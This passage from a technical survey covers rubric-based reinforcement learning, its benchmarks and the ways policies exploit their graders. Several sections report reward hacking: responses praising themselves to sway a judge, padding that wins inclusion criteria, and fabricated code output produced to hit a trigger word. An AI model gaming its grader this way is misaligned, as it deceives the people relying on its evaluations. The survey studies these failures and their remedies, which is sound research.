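| MultiChallenge | 37.4% | 40.3% |
| IFEval, average of strict and loose | 89.9% | 90.0% |
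| Arena-Hard, version 0.1 | 84.8% | 88.8% |
| Arena-Hard, version 2.0 | 30.9% | 31.7% |

For AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge, o3-mini graded the responses instead of the verifier used in training, so the gains are unlikely to come only from exploiting that verifier's weaknesses. The 6.7-point gain on AdvancedIF is too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts, although a second training run might have given a different result. The MultiChallenge gain is weaker evidence, since it amounts to about eight of 273 conversations and could be due to chance.

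Training with RIFL did not make the model's general answers worse, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues saw them get worse when they rewarded a model only for passing checks run by programs. A likely reason is that RIFL's rubrics also cover content, so a response with the right form but no useful content earns no reward.

### Responses that praised themselves

Early in Meta's experiments, the policy began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. The remarks were useless to the user, but they could lead the judge to accept a response that broke an instruction.

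In one published example, a user asks for an invitation to a child's birthday party in the voice of a friendly dragon, with only five exclamation marks and a first paragraph of about 50 words. When an untrained Maverick was the judge, the policy wrote the invitation, counted its exclamation marks underneath, and then rewrote the invitation several times, claiming each time that it now met the limit. With the trained verifier as the judge, the policy wrote a single invitation without the self-praise, but it used ten exclamation marks and only 34 words in the first paragraph.

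The researchers also added two criteria to every rubric:

- The response is clean, without odd additions such as a long evaluation of itself.
- The response is complete, so its last sentence is not cut off.

The second criterion is probably meant to catch responses in which the model keeps revising its answer until it reaches the length limit. Because the reward is all-or-nothing, a response that fails either criterion gets no reward, so self-praise no longer helps the policy if the verifier detects it.

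In a second example, a teacher asked for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. Without the two criteria, the policy followed each joke with a note on the requirements the joke met, then revised one joke and repeated the full set. With the criteria, it wrote only five jokes.

*AdvancedIF* reports that the criteria fully solved the problem in its experiments, but supports this with examples rather than a count of how often the behavior occurred. The criteria resemble the one that Viswanathan and colleagues added to every checklist after their policy began describing answers instead of writing them. In both cases, the researchers had to see the behavior before they could write a criterion against it.

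### ComplexConstraints: up to 40 criteria per prompt

Surge AI's *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, from June 2026, uses longer rubrics, with constraints that depend on each other. It has 75 public test prompts, with 1,559 criteria in total, and 1,000 separate training prompts. Each prompt has 10 to 40 criteria.

One prompt comes from the owner of an Indian restaurant who needs a weekly staff schedule. Surge AI counts 18 interlocking constraints in it, including days off, the languages staff must speak, a dishwasher on every night shift and religious restrictions on preparing pork. For example, moving an employee to respect a day off may leave a shift without a dishwasher. Other constraints are implicit, meaning that a competent professional would follow them without being told.

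An expert in the field wrote each prompt and a reference response, then wrote the rubric. A second expert reviewed the work, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements.

On June 3, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest task pass rate, 40.4%. In five other model families, the newer version scored higher than the older one, usually by a wide margin.

| Newer version | Task pass rate | Earlier version | Task pass rate |
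|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38.7% | GPT-5.4 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.9% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 34.0% | Kimi K2.5 | 18.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.7% | DeepSeek v3.2 | 1.8% |
| Ernie 5.1 | 15.2% | Ernie 4.5 | 0.0% |

With only 75 prompts, small differences such as the one between the two Claude models could be chance. The gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 is too large to be chance, but it may exaggerate the difference in ability. With about 21 criteria per prompt, and assuming each is met or missed independently of the others, a score of 38.7% corresponds to meeting about 96% of individual criteria, and 4.9% to about 87%. A single fault that one model repeats in almost every response would also produce a large gap.

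Surge AI argues that leading models have largely mastered constraints like those in AdvancedIF, so a harder test is needed. It gives no AdvancedIF scores to support this, and GPT-5, at 77.9%, still failed more than a fifth of the dialogues.

### Four rules for writing criteria

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* sets out four rules for rubrics that will serve as rewards.

The first is to make each criterion the smallest *meaningful* unit. Splitting a criterion too far gives credit to wrong answers. For the kettle notice, a rubric could have separate criteria for mentioning a refund deadline, the number 30 and the month of June. A notice that gives the deadline as 30 July would then earn two points out of three, although it would mislead customers. It would earn nothing under a single criterion that requires the notice to give 30 June as the refund deadline.

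The second rule is to grade responses against the user's aim rather than the literal words of the request. Suppose a user summarizes an economics article in fluent Spanish and asks for help to "improve my Spanish." A literal rubric would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary. Surge AI gives another example, in which a user who wants file extensions asks for the last three characters of each filename. The literal answer is wrong for ".jpeg" and ".c", so a good criterion requires the text after the final dot. Surge's writers read several model responses and restate the user's aim in their own words before writing criteria.

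Third, the writer tests each criterion on the judge. The writer grades a reference response by hand and checks that the judge gives the same verdict. They then edit the response so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge rejected a poem for the words "his heart". The writer rewrote the criterion to define poetic alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds, and the judge then gave the right verdict on both versions. For factual criteria, the writer includes the correct answer so that the verdict doesn't depend on the judge's own knowledge.

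The fourth rule is that the writers try each prompt on leading models and adjust its difficulty so that some attempts succeed. But these models are much stronger than the small model that Surge later trained, so a prompt at the right difficulty for them may be far too hard for the small model.

The paper doesn't test the rules separately, but *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides some evidence for concrete criteria. Two judges graded reports by research agents and disagreed on about 28% of the criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or depth. In 100 chatbot conversations, a judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes-or-no criterion about factual accuracy, but matched it exactly only 38% to 58% of the time on four criteria with graded levels, such as helpfulness. The test has just one yes-or-no criterion, so it can't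 establish that such criteria are more reliable in general.

Rao and Callison-Burch also have the judge assess each criterion in a separate call, because when a judge assesses several at once, its verdict on one may affect the others. Their software lets the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion instead of guessing.

### A small model trained on 900 prompts

Surge AI trained Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, on about 900 of the training prompts and kept the rest for testing. GPT-5-mini judged the responses. The reward formula allows for three kinds of criteria:

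reward = (share of required criteria met) + α × (share of bonus criteria met) − β × (share of penalty criteria violated)

For the kettle notice, a phone number for questions could be a bonus criterion, which the policy may omit without losing reward. The rule against telling customers to repair the kettle themselves could be a penalty criterion, which lowers the reward when the policy breaks it but does not raise it when the policy follows it. In this experiment every criterion was required, so the reward was the fractional reward.

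| Test | Qwen3-4B | The same, after training |
|---|---|---|
| ComplexConstraints, held-out prompts (criterion pass rate) | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| AdvancedIF, overall | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| AdvancedIF, complex instructions | 34.1% | 40.1% |
| AdvancedIF, carried context | 28.8% | 35.9% |
| AdvancedIF, system prompt | 22.5% | 34.9% |
| MultiChallenge, overall | 41.1% | 51.2% |
| MultiChallenge, instruction retention | 23.6% | 45.7% |
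| MultiChallenge, self-coherence | 33.5% | 44.0% |
| MultiChallenge, inference memory | 59.5% | 65.3% |

On the held-out prompts, the trained model nearly matched Qwen3-235B, which is about 60 times larger and met 73.9% of the criteria without this training. These results come from one training run, and according to the paper, the size of the gains is more reliable than their exact values.

The gains carried over to conversations even though every training prompt was a single request. In one MultiChallenge conversation, the user first asks for replies of at most three sentences, then eight turns later asks for a full guide to photographing the Milky Way. According to Surge AI, the original model wrote five sentences in each of four attempts, while the trained model always wrote three. Surge argues that keeping track of 19 requirements in one prompt takes the same skill as keeping track of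 them across a conversation. The results only partly support this explanation. The fourth category, versioned editing, also requires a model to remember earlier turns, but judging by the overall MultiChallenge scores, it improved by just one or two points.

Surge AI, which sells expert-written data, describes AdvancedIF as an independent test by different rubric authors, but the *AdvancedIF* preprint names Surge as the vendor for its prompts and rubrics. The people who wrote the training data and the benchmark may have followed similar habits or guidelines, which would make AdvancedIF more similar to the training data than an independent test should be. The gains on MultiChallenge are therefore better evidence of transfer.

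The experiment shows that expert rubrics can train a model well, but it doesn't compare them with model-written rubrics for the same prompts. The paper instead compares its gain of 8.4 points on AdvancedIF with RIFL's 6.7. RIFL started from a much stronger model, which had fewer failures to fix. RIFL removed about 14% of its model's original failures, and Surge's training removed about 12%. RIFL's rubric writer was also trained on thousands of human rubrics, so the comparison isn't between expert and purely synthetic data.

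### Full marks only, or partial credit

The two projects chose opposite rewards. Meta's researchers compared three designs in single runs.

| Reward | Complex instructions | Carried context | System prompt | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.7% | 51.0% | 42.4% | 51.4% |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4% | 56.4% | 51.5% | 58.1% |
| Fractional | 49.8% | 64.4% | 46.5% | 53.6% |
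| Equal mix of the two | 55.7% | 53.3% | 49.5% | 55.7% |

The all-or-nothing reward had the best average, but the fractional reward did 8 points better on carried context. On complex instructions, the fractional reward left the policy almost 11 points worse than before training, which the paper doesn't explain. The last row contains an error, because the three category scores for the mixed reward average 52.8%, not 55.7%. If the category scores are right, the mixed reward did slightly worse than the fractional one. The experiment supports the all-or-nothing reward for this model and these rubrics, but it is weak evidence for a general rule.

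One of Meta's explanations is that verifier errors add noise to the fractional reward. These errors can distort the all-or-nothing reward even more. If the verifier wrongly rejects one of seven criteria in a perfect response, the fractional reward falls from 1 to 0.86, while the all-or-nothing reward falls from 1 to 0.

The length of the rubric may explain more, because methods such as GRPO learn nothing from a group whose responses all earn the same reward. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, give the probability of this for a pass-or-fail reward:

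P(no signal) = qᴳ + (1 − q)ᴳ

Here q is the chance that one response passes, and G is the number of responses in the group. The first term covers groups in which every response passes, and the second covers groups in which every response fails. If the policy meets each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, then q is 0.9 raised to the number of criteria. For groups of eight, the second term gives:

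| Criteria | One response meets all of them | No response in the group does |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 48% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 35% | 3% |
| 20 | 12% | 35% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 89% |

This calculation assumes independence, and neither Meta nor Surge reports such a result, but it suggests why both choices could be sensible. With about seven criteria, which is typical of AdvancedIF, the all-or-nothing reward would almost always separate some responses in a group from others. With 20 criteria, it would fail to do so in about a third of the groups.

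The problem would have been much worse for Surge's small model. A policy that meets 57.9% of criteria would meet all 19 about once in 30,000 responses. The true rate is probably higher, because some prompts are much easier than average, but an all-or-nothing reward would still have given this model very little to learn from. In a separate project with a larger model and agent tasks, Surge AI found that replacing a pass-or-fail reward with one verdict per criterion raised the share of tasks that gave any signal from 16.8% to 82.7%.

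More signal doesn't guarantee better training. Bansal and colleagues, at the investment company Vanguard, trained a small model to rewrite questions to help a search system find the right documents. They compared how many groups of eight had any difference in reward, and how often the top three search results after training included a document with the answer.

| Reward | Groups with a signal | Answer in the first three results |
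|---|---|---|
| No rewriting (the original question) | – | 71.9% |
| Pass or fail | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Finer score for the search results | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| The same, with an expert rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

The finer score produced a signal in six times as many groups, but the trained model's results were no better than those from the user's original question. The expert rubric produced a signal in only a few more groups but improved the results, presumably because it rewarded the right differences.

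Partial credit has a similar risk. If a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria, a response that omits a refund deadline loses only 5% of the reward. A developer could start with partial credit and switch to an all-or-nothing reward once the model often meets the whole rubric, but neither Meta nor Surge tested this switch.

### How much worse model-written rubrics are

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured how much a judge's accuracy depends on who wrote the rubric. Their test has 1,147 pairs of responses with known human preferences. They chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. Human annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request. The same judge then picked the better response without a rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself and with the human-written rubric.

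| Judge | Human rubric | Its own rubric | Gap between the two | No rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9% | 54.6% | 28.3 points | 51.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 84.9% | 57.8% | 27.1 points | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4% | 46.7% | 26.7 points | 40.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 60.4% | 22.1 points | 57.3% |

The gap is about 27 points for most judges, and writing more rubrics did not close it. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria, but only 58.0% with a full rubric it wrote itself.

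When writing rubrics, models often missed that a request was impossible or incomplete. One user asked for Java code to convert SQL queries to MongoDB in "all the cases", which is unrealistic. The human rubric required the response to admit this and state which queries it supports. The model's rubric required particular software libraries and complete coverage, so the judge rejected the honest response and accepted one that falsely claimed to handle everything. Another user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the rate, while the model's rubric checked the arithmetic on an assumed rate. A policy trained with the model's rubric as its reward would learn to make up missing facts.

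The best of five generation methods recovered 53.8% of the human criteria. Depending on the method, 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. But an unmatched criterion isn't necessarily bad. In the savings example, some users would prefer an answer that assumes 3% and says so, so part of the gap may reflect differences in taste rather than errors.

Even with human rubrics, the best judges reached only about 85%. In one case, the judge found that a response lacked the complete code the rubric required, but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. A judge can override the rubric like this whenever it combines the criteria itself, as in the implicit aggregation that Gunjal and colleagues used. Combining the verdicts on each criterion with a fixed formula would prevent this, but it wouldn't prevent errors in the verdicts themselves.

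The 27-point difference is not a reliable guide to the effect in training, because Zhang and colleagues tested only the choice between two responses, on pairs selected to be misleading. When Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on medical questions, clinicians' rubrics led to a HealthBench score only 2.8 points higher than rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer. Nobody has yet published a direct comparison, in which one policy is trained on expert rubrics and another on model-written rubrics for the prompts in ComplexConstraints.

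### Making expert work go further

A developer can also use a limited amount of expert work to improve model-written rubrics. RIFL's rubric writer is the largest example, and its F1 of 0.790 is about twice the best score in RubricBench, 0.383. However, the two scores come from different matching procedures and different kinds of requests. Meta's writers avoided ambiguous requests, so most criteria could be taken from the user's words, while RubricBench includes many requirements that the user never stated. Models seem much better at listing explicit constraints than at working out implicit ones, which suggests that experts should spend their time on the implicit ones.

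*RubricRAG* (2026) takes a cheaper approach by giving the model expert rubrics for similar requests before it writes its own. On medical and research questions, the resulting rubrics were closer to those of experts than rubrics written from a few fixed examples. SFT on expert rubrics worked better still. Similarity to an expert rubric only indirectly measures how well a rubric works as a reward, because a criterion worded differently may work just as well.

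Bansal and colleagues needed only about 100 graded examples for their search task. Experts explained why some rewritten questions worked better than others, and the researchers turned these explanations into four weighted criteria, such as keeping the user's intent and naming the key people or dates. Before training, they checked scores based on the criteria against the experts' grades. They then used the same four criteria for all 79,000 training questions. Sharing the criteria works here because every question needs the same kind of rewriting. General instruction following still needs criteria for each request, because a rubric shared by every prompt could not include the kettle notice's refund deadline.

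## 2026: how models learn to exploit the grader

A verifier's mistakes do more damage in training than in testing, because a policy can learn to write the responses that the verifier wrongly accepts. Before 2026, researchers reading responses had found policies repeating keywords to satisfy a program and praising their own answers to sway a judge. In 2026, several groups measured how much of a rising reward came from wrong verdicts, and others tested remedies.

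### A panel that checks the verifier

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. One verifier supplied the reward. Three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded some of the policy's responses on the same criteria. Their grades never affected training, so a gap between their scores and the verifier's suggests that the verifier graded incorrectly.

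The researchers trained the policy twice in each subject, once with a weak verifier and once with a strong one. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used as a grader. It agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. The strong verifier, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

The exploitation rate measures how many of the policy's latest gains are false. Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training verifier now accepted but had not accepted at the previous check. The rate is the weighted share of these that all three panel judges reject:

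exploitation rate = Σ wnx / Σ wn

Here w is the weight of a criterion, n is 1 if the criterion is newly accepted, and x is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. This invented example uses a rubric for the kettle notice:

| Criterion | Weight | Verifier, previous check | Verifier, now | Panel judges who accept | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the fault | 2 | no | yes | 3 of 3 | new, correct |
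| Gives 30 June as the refund deadline | 3 | no | yes | 0 of 3 | new, wrong |
| Says that no receipt is needed | 1 | no | yes | 1 of 3 | new, not wrong |
| Tells customers to unplug the kettle | 2 | yes | yes | 0 of 3 | not new |
| Gives the shop's address | 1 | no | no | 0 of 3 | not accepted |

The new credits have a total weight of 6, and the one counted as wrong has a weight of 3, so the rate is 50%. The verdict on the unplugging criterion is also wrong, but it doesn't count because the verifier had already accepted that criterion. The receipt criterion isn't counted as wrong because one judge accepted it. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore regard their rates as lower bounds.

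| Subject | Weak verifier, first check | Weak verifier, end of training | Strong verifier, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

The rate showed no upward trend under the strong verifier. In larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate under the weak verifier also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The share of new credits that are wrong can rise even if the policy isn't learning to exploit the verifier, because genuine improvements may become rarer while the number of wrong credits stays the same. Scores on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, which GPT-4.1 graded with clinicians' rubrics, are more direct evidence of harm.

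| Training step | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

After step 200, the policy trained with the weak verifier lost about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports a quarter, which doesn't match its own scores), while the training reward kept rising. The policy still finished well above its starting score, so the weak verifier was useful early in training.

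Some of the 15% to 28% may be errors by the panel, whose members were about as accurate as the strong verifier on about 3,200 expert verdicts in each subject. Gupta and Joshi also cite a finding that nine leading judges make such similar errors that they are worth about two independent votes, so agreement among three judges is weaker evidence than it seems. These problems matter less for the weak verifier, which matched the experts less well than any panel member did.

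### Three types of wrong verdict

GPT-5.4 described the reason for each of 53,447 credits that were wrongly given, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. The examples in this table are invented.

| Type | Share | Criterion | What the notice contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | Apologizes and gives the refund deadline | An apology but no deadline |
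| The verifier infers something the response never states | 34.6% | Says that no receipt is needed | "Just bring the kettle." |
| The verifier accepts a related but different statement | 29.4% | Gives 30 June as the refund deadline | "We close for repairs on 30 June." |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and changed little during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors come from the task of applying a rubric rather than from weaknesses specific to one model.

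In the largest subtype, which accounts for 32.9% of all cases, a criterion requires two things and the response includes only one. A rubric writer can prevent many of these errors by splitting the apology and the deadline into separate criteria, as long as each is still a meaningful unit under Surge AI's rule.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a perfect verifier can reward a worse response if the rubric omits something important. If the kettle rubric had no word limit, a notice with two extra pages of doubtful advice on electrical safety would still get full marks.

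To look for such omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong verifier with the same model before reinforcement learning. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three judges preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also rated the responses from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | After training | Change |
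|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that a response meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% was on criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

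Some of the preference for the original model probably comes from the judges' instructions, which were to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The score for factual correctness was also based on the number of errors rather than their share, so a response with more claims would tend to score lower even if it was no less reliable. When a policy met more of the inclusion criteria on a prompt, it made more incorrect claims, but the share of its claims that were incorrect hardly changed. On HealthBench prompts, the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24. The policy clearly became less concise, but the evidence that it became less truthful is weaker.

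An obvious fix is to add criteria that penalize errors and padding. In Li and colleagues' experiments, such criteria lowered the HealthBench score. But about three quarters of HealthBench's weight rewards including content, so the benchmark may undervalue a model that learns what to leave out.

### Judges with planted biases

A real judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has exploited, or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting a known bias. Their environment, CHERRL, has two judges. One grades the response against the rubric, and the other looks for a chosen feature and gives a bonus of 1 if it finds it:

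reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The policy receives only the total score, but the researchers record both parts. Suppose the planted bias adds 0.5 for self-praise. Kettle notice B, which threatens the customer, meets three of four criteria and scores 0.75. If B also contains self-praise, it scores 1.25, more than notice A, which meets all four criteria and scores 1.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on VerIF's instruction data and on HealthBench, each with one of four biases. They counted exploitation as starting at the first step where the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature had become common in high-scoring responses. Both thresholds are arbitrary, so they tried 12 pairs of values and used the most frequent result.

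| Planted bias in favor of | VerIF data: first step (odds ratio) | HealthBench: first step (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 (1.09) | 91 (0.91) |
| Phrases that bless the user | never | 68 (1.02) |
| A particular format | 301 (0.86) | never |
| Self-praise | 478 (0.53) | 460 (0.57) |

The odds ratio is the odds that a successful response has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, measured over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. Self-praise had an odds ratio of 0.53, so it was rarer in successful responses, and training the policy to write successful responses also discouraged self-praise. Within each data set, the policy took longer to find biases with lower odds ratios. That pattern rests on three runs per data set, but it held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

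After the policy found a bias, the bias seemed to spread faster if the model could easily produce the favored feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the favored words every time but the favored format only 66% of the time, and the format bias was the only one that spread slowly.

Exploitation also made the policy worse at following instructions. Training on VerIF's data without a planted bias raised the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 23.7. But on Arena-Hard, a general test, the policy trained with the bias scored 10.5 and the one trained without it scored 8.5. A developer who relied on Arena-Hard would have missed the problem and might have preferred the exploiting policy.

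Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for signs of exploitation without seeing the two parts of the reward. It detected exploitation in all six affected runs and estimated the starting step to within 16 steps in five of them. The comparison included only affected runs, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Why a trigger is worse than random error

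Random errors mostly weaken the signal. Let FP be the probability that a verifier accepts an incorrect response, and FN the probability that it rejects a correct one. On average, a correct response earns 1 − FN and an incorrect one earns FP. The difference, which Gupta and Joshi call J, is

J = 1 − FP − FN

With a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 10%, J is 0.7, so correct responses keep 70% of the advantage they would have under a perfect verifier. GRPO then rescales the advantages by dividing by the standard deviation. When J is 0, the verdicts carry no information, and when J is negative, training favors incorrect responses.

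A policy can learn even when J is low. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, which makes J 0.2. The model's score on a standard test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, close to the 75.9% it reached with no rewards reversed. But a Llama model collapsed when the rewards were reversed on only 30% of questions.

The formula assumes that error rates stay fixed while the policy changes. Suppose a judge accepts any kettle notice that contains a phrase calling the notice excellent, and 2% of bad notices contain the phrase at first. If the judge makes no other errors, J is 0.98, and an audit before training would find the judge almost perfect. But every bad notice with the phrase gets a full reward, so training makes the phrase more common. When all the notices contain it, the false positive rate is 100% and J is 0.

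Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers they could always check. They altered the verifier so that it also accepted any response containing a certain word. According to Gupta and Joshi, models trained with an accurate verifier solved 85.6% of the sums. When the word was "Certainly", the score stalled at 64.3%, and when it was "python", it fell to 0.6%.

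The two words led to different habits. With "Certainly", the model opened with the word and then mostly calculated as before, but with "python" it wrote code it could not run and made up the output. Both words earned the reward, but only "python" led the model to replace the method that had produced correct answers. A model can also learn to avoid a trigger. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format, the policy stopped using that format and learned almost as well, but later.

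The weak verifier's errors in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment don't seem to have been random. The published error figures are shares of all verdicts, so they must be converted to false positive and false negative rates to calculate J. If the untrained policy met about 30% of criteria, which is close to the panel's estimate, the false positive rate in medicine was about 15% and the false negative rate about 23%, so J was about 0.6. Random errors at those rates should only have slowed training, but the HealthBench score peaked and then fell.

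### Stronger verifiers

A stronger verifier is the best-supported remedy here. It kept the exploitation rate down and reduced the loss of overall quality that judges found when grading without the rubric, by about half in medicine and about four fifths in science. But it costs more to run and can't supply a criterion that the rubric lacks.

Training with reasoning judges may also make exploitation harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained this way also learned to fool the stronger judge used to check them, and won 89.6% of creative writing comparisons by doing so. Training a judge to resist known triggers helps but leaves it vulnerable to others. In one set of mathematics runs, this training cut the average number of false positives from 655 to 42, but a new search found triggers that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

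A program can do part of the judging. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, which trains models on images and text, a language model copies the relevant value from a response and a program compares it with the target. The language model isn't given the target, because if it were given a refund deadline of 30 June, it might return that date for a notice that doesn't include one. In the paper's audits, this method produced fewer false positives that a policy could exploit. The method is suited to checking dates and numbers, but not tone.

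### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric is easier for a policy to exploit because the same shortcut earns a reward at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes a random part of each rubric at each training step. The judge grades all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that GRPO can compare them fairly. The method adds no calls to the judge.

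GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, graded the policy on separate test prompts. These are Claude's scores for a policy with 8 billion parameters:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
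| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, compared with 16.4 points when half the criteria were dropped. The peaks are similar, so dropout helps most when developers don't know at which step to stop training, and would add little if they did.

The method's mathematics may explain why it only slows the decline. If each criterion is dropped with probability f, then before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a response's average advantage shrinks by the factor 1 − f and its variance is

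variance = f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²

Here δₖ is the difference between the response's verdict on criterion k and the group's average verdict. Suppose every weight is 1 and half the criteria are dropped. A response that is ahead by 1 on a single criterion has a variance of 0.25, while one that is ahead by 0.1 on each of ten criteria has the same total lead but a variance of 0.025. Dropout therefore makes the reward for a narrow shortcut vary more, but the shortcut still raises the reward on average. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

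Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of random dropping. If three criteria reward clear organization and each is independently dropped half the time, all three disappear together in only one step out of eight. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes them together half the time, and gave better scores in both subjects at every model size. Giving more weight to criteria on which the responses differed did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, scoring 27.0% in medicine. Each setting had one run, so the small differences in medicine are uncertain.

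### Separating excellent responses from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that reward errors do the most harm at the top of the scale. Under the formula behind direct preference optimization, the ideal policy gives a response a probability proportional to Q·exp(r/β), where Q is its probability under the reference model and r is its reward. With β at 0.2, raising r from 0.5 to 1 multiplies a response's probability by about 12 relative to the others. Misjudging two poor responses has little effect because the policy will rarely write either. In the paper's calculations, a reward that ranks the best 10% of responses correctly works almost as well as a perfect one after moderate training, even if it ranks the rest in reverse order.

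That calculation assumes that no poor response receives a top score. An exploit is a poor response that does, so it counts as an error at the top of the scale.

To sharpen a rubric, the method grades a pool of responses, takes the two with the highest scores, and has GPT-4.1 turn the differences between them into new or revised criteria. If two kettle notices both meet the whole rubric but only one says where to take the kettle, the rubric gains a criterion about the location. RubricHub later used a similar step. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each version of the rubrics:

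| Rubric for medical prompts | Wins against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Refined with one pair of good responses | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| Refined with one pair of excellent responses | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Refined with four excellent pairs | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Refined with four excellent pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 35.1% |

GPT-4.1 also judged the wins, so the HealthBench scores are the more independent evidence. They support the claim that excellent responses produce better rubrics than good ones. Zhang and colleagues also report that the refined rubrics reduced exploitation in longer runs. But comparing two excellent responses will often suggest something else to include, so the method could worsen the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

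### Revising the rubric during training

When Meta's researchers saw their policy praising itself, they added a criterion by hand. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this. At each update, a language model examines the policy's latest responses for exploitation and for flaws in the rubric. Another model searches a record of earlier problems and revisions, then adds, rewrites, reweights or deletes criteria. It can also raise the standard when the policy almost always meets a criterion.

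The researchers tested whether the timing of the revisions matters by also training a policy with the finished rubric from the start.

| Rubric used in training | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version throughout | 38.9% | 33.7% | 35.2% |
| Revised without the record | 39.1% | 33.9% | 35.3% |
| Final version throughout | 40.9% | 35.5% | 36.1% |
| Revised with the record | 41.2% | 35.5% | 36.3% |

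Almost all the gain came from having a better rubric, and very little from changing it during training. Analyzing one policy's failures produced useful criteria, and a second policy could then train on them with the rubric fixed. The gain was measured in benchmark scores, which don't show how much exploitation the revisions prevented. Running the analysis alongside training added only about 5% to the training time but used about 2.7 million tokens per step.

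*RubricArmor* (2026) makes its repairs earlier, before reinforcement learning starts. A developer could combine it with either dropout or later revisions.

### Knowing when to stop

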